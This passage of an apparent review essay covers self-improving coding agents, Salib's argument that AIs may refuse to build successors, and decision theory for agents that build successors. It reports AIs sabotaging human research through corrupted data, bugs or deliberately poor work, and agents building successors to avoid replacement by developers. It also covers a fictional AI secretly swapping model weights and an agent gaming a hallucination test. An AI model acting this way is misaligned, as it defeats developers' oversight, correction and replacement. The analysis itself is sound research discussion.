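| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
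| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the agent faster at one task and makes it abandon another. The test score doesn't fall, because the agent was already too slow at the abandoned task to score on it. With 2k tasks, k such updates raise the test score from 0 to k and halve the true score.

This example is more worrying in practice than the contrary candidate because nobody in it is trying to fool the gate. But a single test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss after the first update, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time. They leave open how quickly performance could drift if whoever proposes the updates adapts to the testing schedule.

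### From proofs to experiments

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only when it finds a proof that making a particular change now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary method for solving problems and a second program that searches for such proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. The expected utility of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better change later, so a change has to be worth more than further searching.

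According to Moser and colleagues, any machine that accepts only the improvements it can prove will miss infinitely many others. In practice, it would miss nearly all improvements. For example, an extra tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody knows how to prove which.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. They started with one coding agent, made of a language model and two simple tools. The model stays fixed, but the agent can edit its code. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its test runs, decides on a new feature and creates a new agent by adding that feature to its code. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well. The archive keeps every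 agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues used one fixed agent to modify all the others, the gains soon tapered off.

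Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected them and cut off the line that led to the best agent. Even if a sound and complete gate for single steps existed, using it might therefore be a mistake.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that two earlier systems used to choose parents with the performance of the best descendants, and found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44. Their own system rates an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. The corresponding correlations for this estimate were 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

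In a comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, all the systems started at 40 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. More impressively, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A longer run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which humans have checked, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

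It is reasonable to ask whether these agents became better programmers or just better at particular tests. Both papers tried their best agents on tasks from outside the search:

| Search | Tasks used in the search | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | 20.0% → 50.0% | 14.2% → 28.9% (Polyglot) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | 14.0% → 38.0% | 20.0% → 24.5% (SWE-bench) |
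| Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% → 61.4% | 34.8% → 40.1% (unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks) |

The agents also improved on the other tasks in every case, so a large part of the progress is real. These gains were always smaller than those on the tasks used in the search, though partly because the benchmarks differ. In the Polyglot run, which gives a cleaner comparison, the score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Choosing the highest scorer from many candidates favours agents that were lucky on the search tasks, so a smaller gain on the full benchmark is to be expected.

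In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to reduce a model's hallucinations. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem.

### How much evidence an update needs

An update that fixes some of an agent's failures may also break tasks it used to handle. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which an update is certain to help, for agents that change their harness but not their model. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails, and suppose the update changes its average reward on the other tasks by at most δ. In the worst case, that average falls by δ, which lowers the overall average by (1 − Z)δ. The update is certain to help if gains on the failed tasks raise the overall average by more than this.

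For example, if the agent fails 30 percent of its tasks and δ is 0.05, the possible loss is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The average reward on the failed tasks must then rise by more than 0.035/0.3, or about 0.12.

A real gate has only estimates of these quantities, so Cai and colleagues add a margin for error. Their rule limits the probability of adopting a harmful update, and the guaranteed gains add up over many updates. But if Z and δ are both 0.05, the rule can't approve anything once the average reward exceeds about 0.95, even if a better version exists. A second rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, can approve improvements closer to a perfect score, but it needs more testing as the score rises. In the worst case, any reliable method needs a number of test runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining distance to a perfect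 score.

Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with data science problems, in which an agent proposed 288 changes to its harness. The original validation, which used 48 tasks at a time, approved two. In later, more thorough tests, about a third of the changes seemed to meet the target, though some of these probably did so by luck. Cai and colleagues re-examined the three changes with the strongest evidence and could confirm one, which the original validation had rejected. It improved the agent's average by at least 5.6 points on the tasks in question. Cautious validation can therefore reject real improvements, in this case because there was too little test data, not because of self-reference.

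### Letting the test improve too

A fixed test can also hold back progress. Alex Iacob says in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news article, that the quality of the test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

Their search runs in stages, each with one fixed AI reviewer that grades the agents. During each stage, the search also develops rival reviewers and scores them against a fixed set of reference cases, such as code changes that people have already accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, the best rival replaces the current reviewer if it scores higher. The search then deletes all the grades that depended on the old reviewer, because they measured something different from what the new reviewer measures.

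On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the coding agent still had to pass ordinary tests, and the reviewer's grades provided extra guidance. The best agent solved 82.1 percent of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0 percent for a similar search with fixed evaluation. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8 percent in a standard harness at the same low reasoning effort and 83.0 percent at high effort. The gain on Polyglot was smaller, from 69.9 to 71.7 percent.

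The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. For scientific papers, Iacob and colleagues used a panel of four AI reviewers, and the average acceptance rate rose from 21.8 percent with fixed evaluation to 40.5 percent. But one reviewer accepted 5 percent of the best agent's papers and another accepted 86 percent, so it isn't clear what acceptance means. No humans reviewed the papers. For mathematical proofs, the best agent scored 4.33 out of 7 and a prover designed by people scored 4.07, but this lead disappears without the grader that the search produced.

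One reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and predicted the human papers' real outcomes with 80 percent accuracy. This reward corrects the bias crudely, since it penalises a reviewer for accepting a good AI-written paper.

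The method still has a ceiling, because although the agents no longer face a fixed test, their reviewers do. Each new reviewer has to do better than the last on the same reference cases. Measurement error can also let a worse reviewer replace a better one. If every reviewer's measured score is within η of its true score, the new reviewer could be worse than the old one by up to 2η.

### Why this progress is compatible with the theorems

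These systems are all consistent with the theorem about gates. They use finite tests and a limited number of proposals, and they miss improvements and accept some harmful changes. They show that a search can make a lot of progress without a perfect gate, mainly because it can recover from mistakes. An archive keeps the older versions, so a bad successor wastes only some computing time.

These searches don't contradict Alexander's theorem either. No agent in them knows that its successor is truthful, and none works alone, since people supplied the language model, the tests and the rules of the search. The model's weights also stay the same, so the successors improve by using the same model more effectively, and Alexander's ranking doesn't measure that kind of improvement.

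Judging a successor is harder for a maker that intends to hand over control. Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect version of their estimate would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions, but they assume that every test is repeatable and that only the final agent matters. An agent that controls a dam can test its successor on a thousand simulated floods, but it can't undo the damage a real flood does to a town. The tests in these experiments also measure only whether an agent completes its tasks, so a capable successor with a different goal could pass them just as easily.

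## Why an agent might decline to build a more capable successor

An agent that can't tell whether a more capable successor would keep its goal may do better not to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that most agents able to improve themselves would have a good reason not to, because a smarter successor would threaten its maker in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people. Accounts of AI risk usually assume instead that such agents would improve themselves, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

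### The argument

Salib borrows three premises from the case that advanced AI endangers people, none of which depends on the AI's maker being human. First, any level of ability can go with almost any goal, so a smarter agent need not have a better goal. Second, agents with very different goals still have reason to protect themselves and gather resources, which brings them into conflict with others. Third, nobody knows how to ensure that a new AI has the goal its maker intended, a problem researchers call the alignment problem.

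In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The steel AI begins to dismantle the computers its maker runs on. When the maker tries to disable it, it destroys the maker.

Copying an agent's objective into a successor may not give the successor the same goal. If the agent's objective counts only the paper clips it produces itself, a successor with a copy of that objective is a rival. The agent could avoid this by having both maximise one shared number, stored in one place. Even then, the objective only determines what training rewards, and the successor may learn to pursue something else that happened to accompany the reward. Salib cites an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. When researchers later gave the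 agent twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Suppose the paper clip AI has similarly learned to value bending metal into paper clips. It trains a successor on the same original objective it was trained on, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and learns to value casting. This is an improvement under the original objective, but the maker would see it as a waste of metal that could have been bent. As with the warehouse network that valued either parcels or log entries, the maker can't just pass on its learned goal, because it doesn't know which of its billions of weights encode that goal.

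Salib gives several reasons to expect such mismatches. Many goals earn the same reward in training, so an agent will probably come across an unintended one first. A concrete goal, such as finding food, is also easier to plan around than an abstract one, such as having many descendants. Developers also discard systems that openly tamper with their reward, which selects against agents that pursue the reward directly.

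These are good reasons to think that an agent's goal will differ from its training objective, but weaker reasons to think that it will differ from its successor's goal, which is the difference that matters to the maker. Two agents with similar designs and training might misunderstand the objective in the same way. Salib replies that a more capable successor has to find new strategies and may come to value them for their own sake. That makes a mismatch plausible, but the maker's decision depends on how likely a mismatch is, which the argument doesn't establish.

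### Changing itself instead

In a podcast interview with Salib, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Alan Rozenshtein raised the possibility that an agent could avoid the problem by improving itself instead of building a separate successor. When one person relies on another, the two may want different things, but we don't usually worry about this when someone goes to school to improve themselves.

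Salib answered that the danger comes from the further training, wherever the new weights end up. An agent that enlarged its own network and trained it further might turn from a paper clip maximiser into a system that tampers with its reward. Salib adds that if the improved system, AI2, would not share the maker's goal, the maker should "neither create AI2 nor become AI2". Salib sets aside whether the changed agent would still be the same individual, because the decision depends only on what happens to the goal.

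This is right for an agent that judges changes by its present goal. Self-modification may be the riskier choice, because no original remains to notice that something has gone wrong. The agent could save its old weights first, but the changed agent would judge the backup by its new goal and might refuse to restore it. A backup is a safeguard only if something else decides whether to restore it, such as an unchanged copy that keeps running during the test.

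### The order in which abilities appear

According to Salib, whether an agent declines to build a more capable successor depends on its ability to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved version with its present goal. These abilities could appear in six orders. Salib rates how dangerous each order looks for people, then how dangerous the world would be if that order were likely.

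| Order | What the agent does | Danger at first sight | Danger if the order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align the result | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align the result | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Holds back until it has both other abilities | Low | Low |
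| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib thinks an agent will most likely become able to see the risk in self-improvement first, then to improve itself, and then to align the improved system, because he expects easier abilities to appear earlier. To see the risk, an agent only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable agent might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be very good at machine learning research. Alignment is harder still, because aligned systems are probably a small share of the more capable systems an agent could build, so it should find many unaligned ones first. The evidence in 2024 fitted this ranking. Most people could follow the argument for AI risk, few could advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody had solved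 alignment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

This implies that progress should level off for a while when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did.

The last column of the table follows from this argument. If AIs were likely to solve alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should be about to solve alignment too. If alignment usually came before an agent could see the risk, it would have to happen without deliberate effort, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise the same moral truths. That might be good for people.

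But this assumes that the same problems are hard for people and for AIs. An AI that had learned to read its own weights might find it easy to pass on its goal, while people still couldn't tell what that goal was. Its solution would then protect only its own goal. The orders also leave out how much time passes between the abilities. An agent that improves itself for a week before it sees the risk might stop near human level, while one that does so for two years might stop only when nobody could control it.

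A language model can explain Salib's argument when asked, but that doesn't show that it would think of the risk while working on a training program, or that it has a lasting goal to protect.

### Two views of an AI that can edit itself

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs that can improve themselves probably will. This prediction is about a time when AIs can change themselves freely, perhaps because they understand their own weights or have designed a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. Salib would also expect an AI with such control to go ahead, because it could align the result. The two predictions conflict only for the period before AIs have that control.

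According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI in the book named Sable tries to improve itself but finds that further training would change its goals. It also isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand, so it secretly replaces the weights of a smaller model that a company is about to release, and uses that model to gain influence over the public. Though fictional, the story illustrates an important limit of Salib's conclusion, because an agent that declines to retrain itself can still gain a lot of power in other ways.

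The supplement also gives a reason to doubt that an agent would want to keep all its present goals. An AI with conflicting drives would have to settle the conflict, and might get rid of some of them. For example, an AI with something like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. Such an agent would have less reason to hold back than Salib's paper clip AI, because it would welcome changes to its goals that fixed what it considered flaws.

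### Improvements that may need no new alignment

An agent can become more capable without retraining, for instance by moving the same weights to faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is fairly low-risk but points out that it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. Greater speed might also change an agent's priorities. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would find the physical world painfully slow and might come to care about different things.

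Neither point is decisive. An agent can rent faster machines without building a factory, and the same weights give the same response to the same input however fast they run. Speed could put the agent in unfamiliar situations, but so could many other things it does. The coding agents described earlier also became much better at their tasks through changes to their tools and working methods, with no change to their underlying models. An agent therefore seems able to improve a good deal before it has to risk changing its weights.

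Copies raise a different problem, which is that they could compete with each other. Salib expects most agents to have self-directed goals, because training has to reward an agent for what it does itself. An AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little. Millions of copies with self-directed goals would be competitors. But Salib has also argued that the goal an agent learns can differ from its reward, and an agent rewarded for bending its own metal might learn to value bent metal, whoever bends it. Its copies would then be allies. Salib adds that large groups can behave in ways that none of their members want, as corporations and governments sometimes do. An agent could reduce that danger by making a few copies for one task and deleting them afterwards.

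Another reply is that simple goals are easier to pass on. An agent that wants only paper clips might be able to write down its whole goal and check a successor against it, which would be much harder for an agent with something like human values. If so, agents with the simplest and least humane goals would improve themselves first, while caution held back those with more humane ones. This concern is serious for an agent with an explicit utility function, but less clear for a trained network, where even a goal that takes three words to describe may be impossible to find in the weights.

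An agent might also proceed in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that no AI has to align a vastly smarter system, since each can build a successor that is only slightly more capable than itself. Suppose an agent can do research tasks that take a person 12 months and wants a successor that can do 24-month tasks. It could have many 12-month agents grade a single piece of the successor's work. It could also train the successor to forecast past events whose outcomes the agent knows but the successor doesn't.

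These methods could let a weaker maker train a stronger successor, but they mainly test whether the successor gives good answers. A commenter objects that checking alignment work is much harder than checking a program, so the proposal assumes part of what it needs to prove. Small steps probably do make each handover safer, though errors can still add up from one successor to the next.

The reply also quotes the book's answer that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment and, if honest, would tell its developers so. Salib holds a similar view of what such an AI would know but draws a more hopeful conclusion.

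### Rivals and replacement

An agent may not have the option of carrying on as before, which the discussion so far has assumed. Suppose an agent with a world-directed goal has a 60 percent chance of achieving it if left alone. A successor with the same goal would have a 95 percent chance, and one with a different goal would reduce the chance to 10 percent. By the same calculation as for making a second agent, building the successor improves the agent's chances only if the agent is more than 59 percent sure that the successor would share its goal.

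Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that developers will soon replace the agent with a model that would also leave its goal a 10 percent chance. Waiting then gives the goal only a 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 chance. If building a successor first would prevent the replacement, the agent should build one as long as it is more than about 12 percent sure that the successor's goal would match its own. An agent that expects to be replaced may therefore accept a successor that it would otherwise reject.

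The effect is much smaller if the developers' next model would probably pursue a similar goal. If the goal still had a 50 percent chance under that model, the threshold would be about 49 percent. Salib notes that an agent might even gladly accept replacement by a system perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

Rivals create the same pressure. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, the LessWrong user KvmanThinking (2025) asked how an AI could begin to improve itself if keeping its values through the change already required great intelligence. Another user, faul_sname, replied that if 99 of 100 agents refrain from building a more capable successor, the remaining one will build it. That agent might not care what its successor wants, or might wrongly believe that the successor shares its goals. Even if each of the 100 agents independently had a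 99 percent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them would refrain would be only about 37 percent.

Salib hopes that AIs could cooperate to avoid this. They might show one another their code, and agreement would be easier because only a few agents would be able to improve themselves at first. But people could keep building new AIs outside the group, so Salib suggests that the AIs might sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing useless results. They would have an extra motive to do this because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. So an agent that declines to build a successor isn't necessarily safe.

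### What developers would have it do

An agent's reluctance matters only if the agent gets to decide. Griffin Young, commenting on an early version of Salib's argument, thought that self-improving AI was more likely to come from people who designed it to improve itself, which might make the AI's motives irrelevant. Josh Snider likewise predicted in KvmanThinking's discussion that if AIs become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. Salib doesn't deny this, and warns in the paper that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level themselves. In the interview with Rozenshtein, Salib also said that leading companies were deliberately building systems that could help with AI research.

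Today's systems also show little sign of weighing the question. In the same 2025 discussion, faul_sname said that a language model told to speed up code for graphics chips would reorder operations and write tests, but would be very unlikely to consider whether the code might help train a competitor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why we should expect a system that can build successors to have a stable goal that it would try to preserve. KvmanThinking answered that an agent with almost any utility function would act to keep it, but this assumes that the system has one, which is uncertain for language models. Salib's argument gives an agent without a lasting goal no reason to decline to build a successor.

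By 2026, Anthropic was using its Claude models for much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 4, 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a test of speeding up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

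People still chose most of the goals. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and an AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic said it had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without people, but that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

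One of the experiments addressed a problem that an agent would face in building a more capable successor. Claude agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the stronger model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of it in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The score also didn't measure the stronger model's goal, only its answers.

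This evidence doesn't refute Salib's prediction of a plateau, which applies only if AIs get to decide. But it suggests that the prediction matters little in practice while developers assign the work and models carry it out. The models' cooperation also doesn't show that they have examined the risk and accepted it, because they may have no lasting goal that a successor could threaten, or they may want what their developers want.

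Anthropic suggests that if AIs did take over the whole process, they might find new solutions to alignment, or prove "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they couldn't. The second possibility is close to what Salib predicts, but Anthropic offers no evidence that a model would halt development. It also warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

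A model that did object might refuse openly, or it might quietly do the work badly. Developers would need to tell sabotage from an honest mistake. That is becoming harder because human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which has been using Claude to review every proposed change. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), that organisations need tools to verify that AI systems' work is correct and matches human intentions.

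Developers face a similar problem with rivals. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. An AI company that sees the danger in a more capable system may therefore keep building it because it expects someone else to build one anyway, just as a cautious AI might.

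## How the answer depends on the agent's decision theory

An agent that builds a successor chooses both the successor's goal and its method of making decisions. Some agents would get more of what they want from a successor that has the same goal but a different method, even though an agent presumably uses its own method because it thinks the method works.

A decision theory is a rule for choosing actions given beliefs and a goal. The main theories lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, but to different choices when someone else acts on a prediction of what the agent will choose, or when another agent reasons in the same way. Both situations could easily arise for a program, because others can read its code or copy it.

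### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the closed box alone or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time fixes the contents of the closed box. She puts $1,000,000 in it if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to take both.

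An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had done. Taking one box would be strong evidence that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box, so the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is worth only 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so the agent takes one box.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act causes, and nothing it does now can change what is in the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. The agent therefore takes both, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. Such agents leave with $11,000 on average.

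Now suppose a causal agent hears about the game in advance and can write the program that will play it. If the predictor has not yet examined the program, writing one that takes only the closed box will cause her to fill that box with probability 0.99. A one-boxing program is then worth $990,000 to the agent on average, and a two-boxing program only $11,000. The agent therefore builds a one-boxer, even though it would take both boxes if it were playing the game itself. If the predictor has already made her prediction, the same agent, with the same goal, builds a two-boxer.

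The agent could get the same result by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent using causal decision theory would readily commit itself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if it could do so before the prediction.

### Son of CDT

A causal agent that doesn't know which games its successor will face needs a more general design, often called "son of CDT" (CDT is causal decision theory). According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT*, such a successor gives special importance to the moment when its maker wrote its code. It takes one box if a predictor has examined the successor itself. If the predictor examined only the maker and inferred what kind of successor the maker would write, the successor takes both, because the maker could no longer influence that earlier examination and had no reason to give up the extra $1,000. Any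 agents that the successor builds inherit the same cut-off date.

The cut-off can be expensive. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine a researcher who has a copy of a wealthy agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if the agent seems sure to pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would never pay. If the original code shows that the agent would do this, the researcher won't release the virus.

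A causal agent declines the rewrite because it reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on its old code, which it can no longer affect. If the virus is coming anyway, being able to pay reduces the agent's loss from $150 million to $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. It would decline even if the offer came before the researcher obtained the code, because the original code would already be fixed. Any successor it built would have the same weakness.

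An agent that follows causal decision theory fixes the problems that begin after it gets the chance to change, but deliberately leaves the earlier ones in place. Designers therefore have good reason not to assume that a clever agent will repair its own decision theory.

### Does the instability count against the theory?

Defenders of causal decision theory can accept all of this. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the standard reply to the philosopher James Joyce: Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational agents. On this view, someone who takes both boxes has done as well as possible with the boxes in front of them. A causal decision theorist can also consistently build a one-boxer before the prediction, because building it causes the money to be there. Similarly, if a billionaire paid people to become bad at arithmetic, it might be rational to accept, but that would not show that arithmetic is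 flawed.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can invent a problem to reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will choose, not to how it reaches that choice, so any agent can collect the money by predictably taking one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes the milder criticism that taking one box is the best policy when judged in advance, so the causal agent's choice to take both is worse from that viewpoint.

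*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains that the simplest argument for taking both boxes is that one shouldn't choose an act while knowing that a particular alternative would leave one better off. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, which causal decision theory appears to violate. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the wider debate as ongoing.

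This dispute matters less than one might expect for predicting what an agent would build. Both sides agree that a causal agent would build a one-boxer if it could do so in time, though they disagree about whether it would be correcting a mistake by doing so.

In some problems, a causal agent has no stable choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can also bet on whether the predictor was wrong. Once the agent leans towards one box, it starts to believe that the predictor expected one box. It then prefers to take both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong. An agent that foresaw that it would keep changing its mind might want to leave the choice to a simpler program.

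### Playing against a copy

A copy creates a similar problem without any predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Original cooperates** | 2 each | Original 0, copy 3 |
| **Original defects** | Original 3, copy 0 | 1 each |

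Suppose both players run the same deterministic program on the same information. A causal agent assigns some probability p to the copy cooperating and holds it fixed. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1.

An evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence that the copy will choose the same way. It therefore cooperates, because it expects to get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

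Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, reaches the same answer for a different reason. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome, given that everything computing that function produces the same output. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even though neither influences the other. Similarly, the agent and its copy can't reach different conclusions, so the agent compares only the outcomes in which both do the same thing.

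An updateless agent, which does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, also cooperates if it takes into account that its copies will follow the same policy.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the two players don't always choose alike. Let m be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better if m is above 0.75. At 90 percent, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. This threshold matters for language models because two agents with the same weights can have different instructions and histories, which can make their choices less likely to match. For example, an agent that has just read a warning about cheaters may no longer choose as the other does. A functional agent would also have to consider why the choices tend to match, since a mere statistical correlation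 wouldn't be a reason to cooperate.

That difference separates functional from evidential agents in another blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains all this and asks for the money.

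An evidential agent that receives the message pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average (0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million), while one that would refuse loses only $0.6 million. If an evidential agent could build its successor before the researcher made the prediction, it would build one that refused. So an evidential agent, too, can want a successor that decides differently from itself.

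An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, takes one box and cooperates with its copy, so none of these cases gives it a reason to replace its decision theory. This is attractive, but it doesn't prove that the theory is stable. To apply the theory, an agent has to work out what would be true if a fixed program gave an output that it doesn't in fact give, and nobody has a satisfactory general definition of what that means.

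### Copying for selfish reasons

If two copies have the same world-directed goal, they agree on the score of every outcome, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Decision theory then matters mainly for coordination. For example, two identical searchers with identical information may both go to the same building, so they need labels, messages or a coin flip to make them behave differently.

Copies with self-directed goals are more likely to end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each wants reward for itself. Suppose an agent would earn 1.5 by working alone, and making a copy would lead to the game in the table. An evidential or functional agent expects that both will cooperate and that it will earn 2, so it makes the copy. A causal agent expects that both will defect and that it will earn 1, so it works alone. These agents have the same goal and abilities, and differ only in how they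 treat the link between their own choice and the copy's.

A causal agent that can rewrite itself has a third option. Soares and Fallenstein show that it would change its own program before it is copied, so that both agents cooperate and earn 2. After the copying, it would see no reason to change, because the change would no longer affect the copy. A causal agent that understood its situation would therefore modify itself before replicating.

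Matching choices don't help if there is too little reward to share. In the earlier race for a single reward, making a copy lowered a selfish agent's expected reward from 0.6 to 0.42, and agreeing to share the reward equally would not raise it. A selfish agent has reason to create a symmetrical group of n agents only if the group's total reward is more than n times what one agent would earn alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma above meets this condition, since 4 is more than 2 × 1.5.

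The original would do better if the copy handed over its result, but no decision theory can ensure this, because each takes the copy's goal as given.

### Delegates that others can read

Cooperation is harder between agents that aren't copies, because neither has a reason to expect the other to choose as it does. One solution is for each agent to hand its decision to a program that the other can read. If neither agent can gain by submitting a different program, the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

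The oldest example is a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces this idea back to the 1980s. Its weakness is that two programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other.

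*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barász, LaVictoire and colleagues, offers a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with it. When FairBot meets itself, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, but Löb's theorem breaks the deadlock:

1. Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
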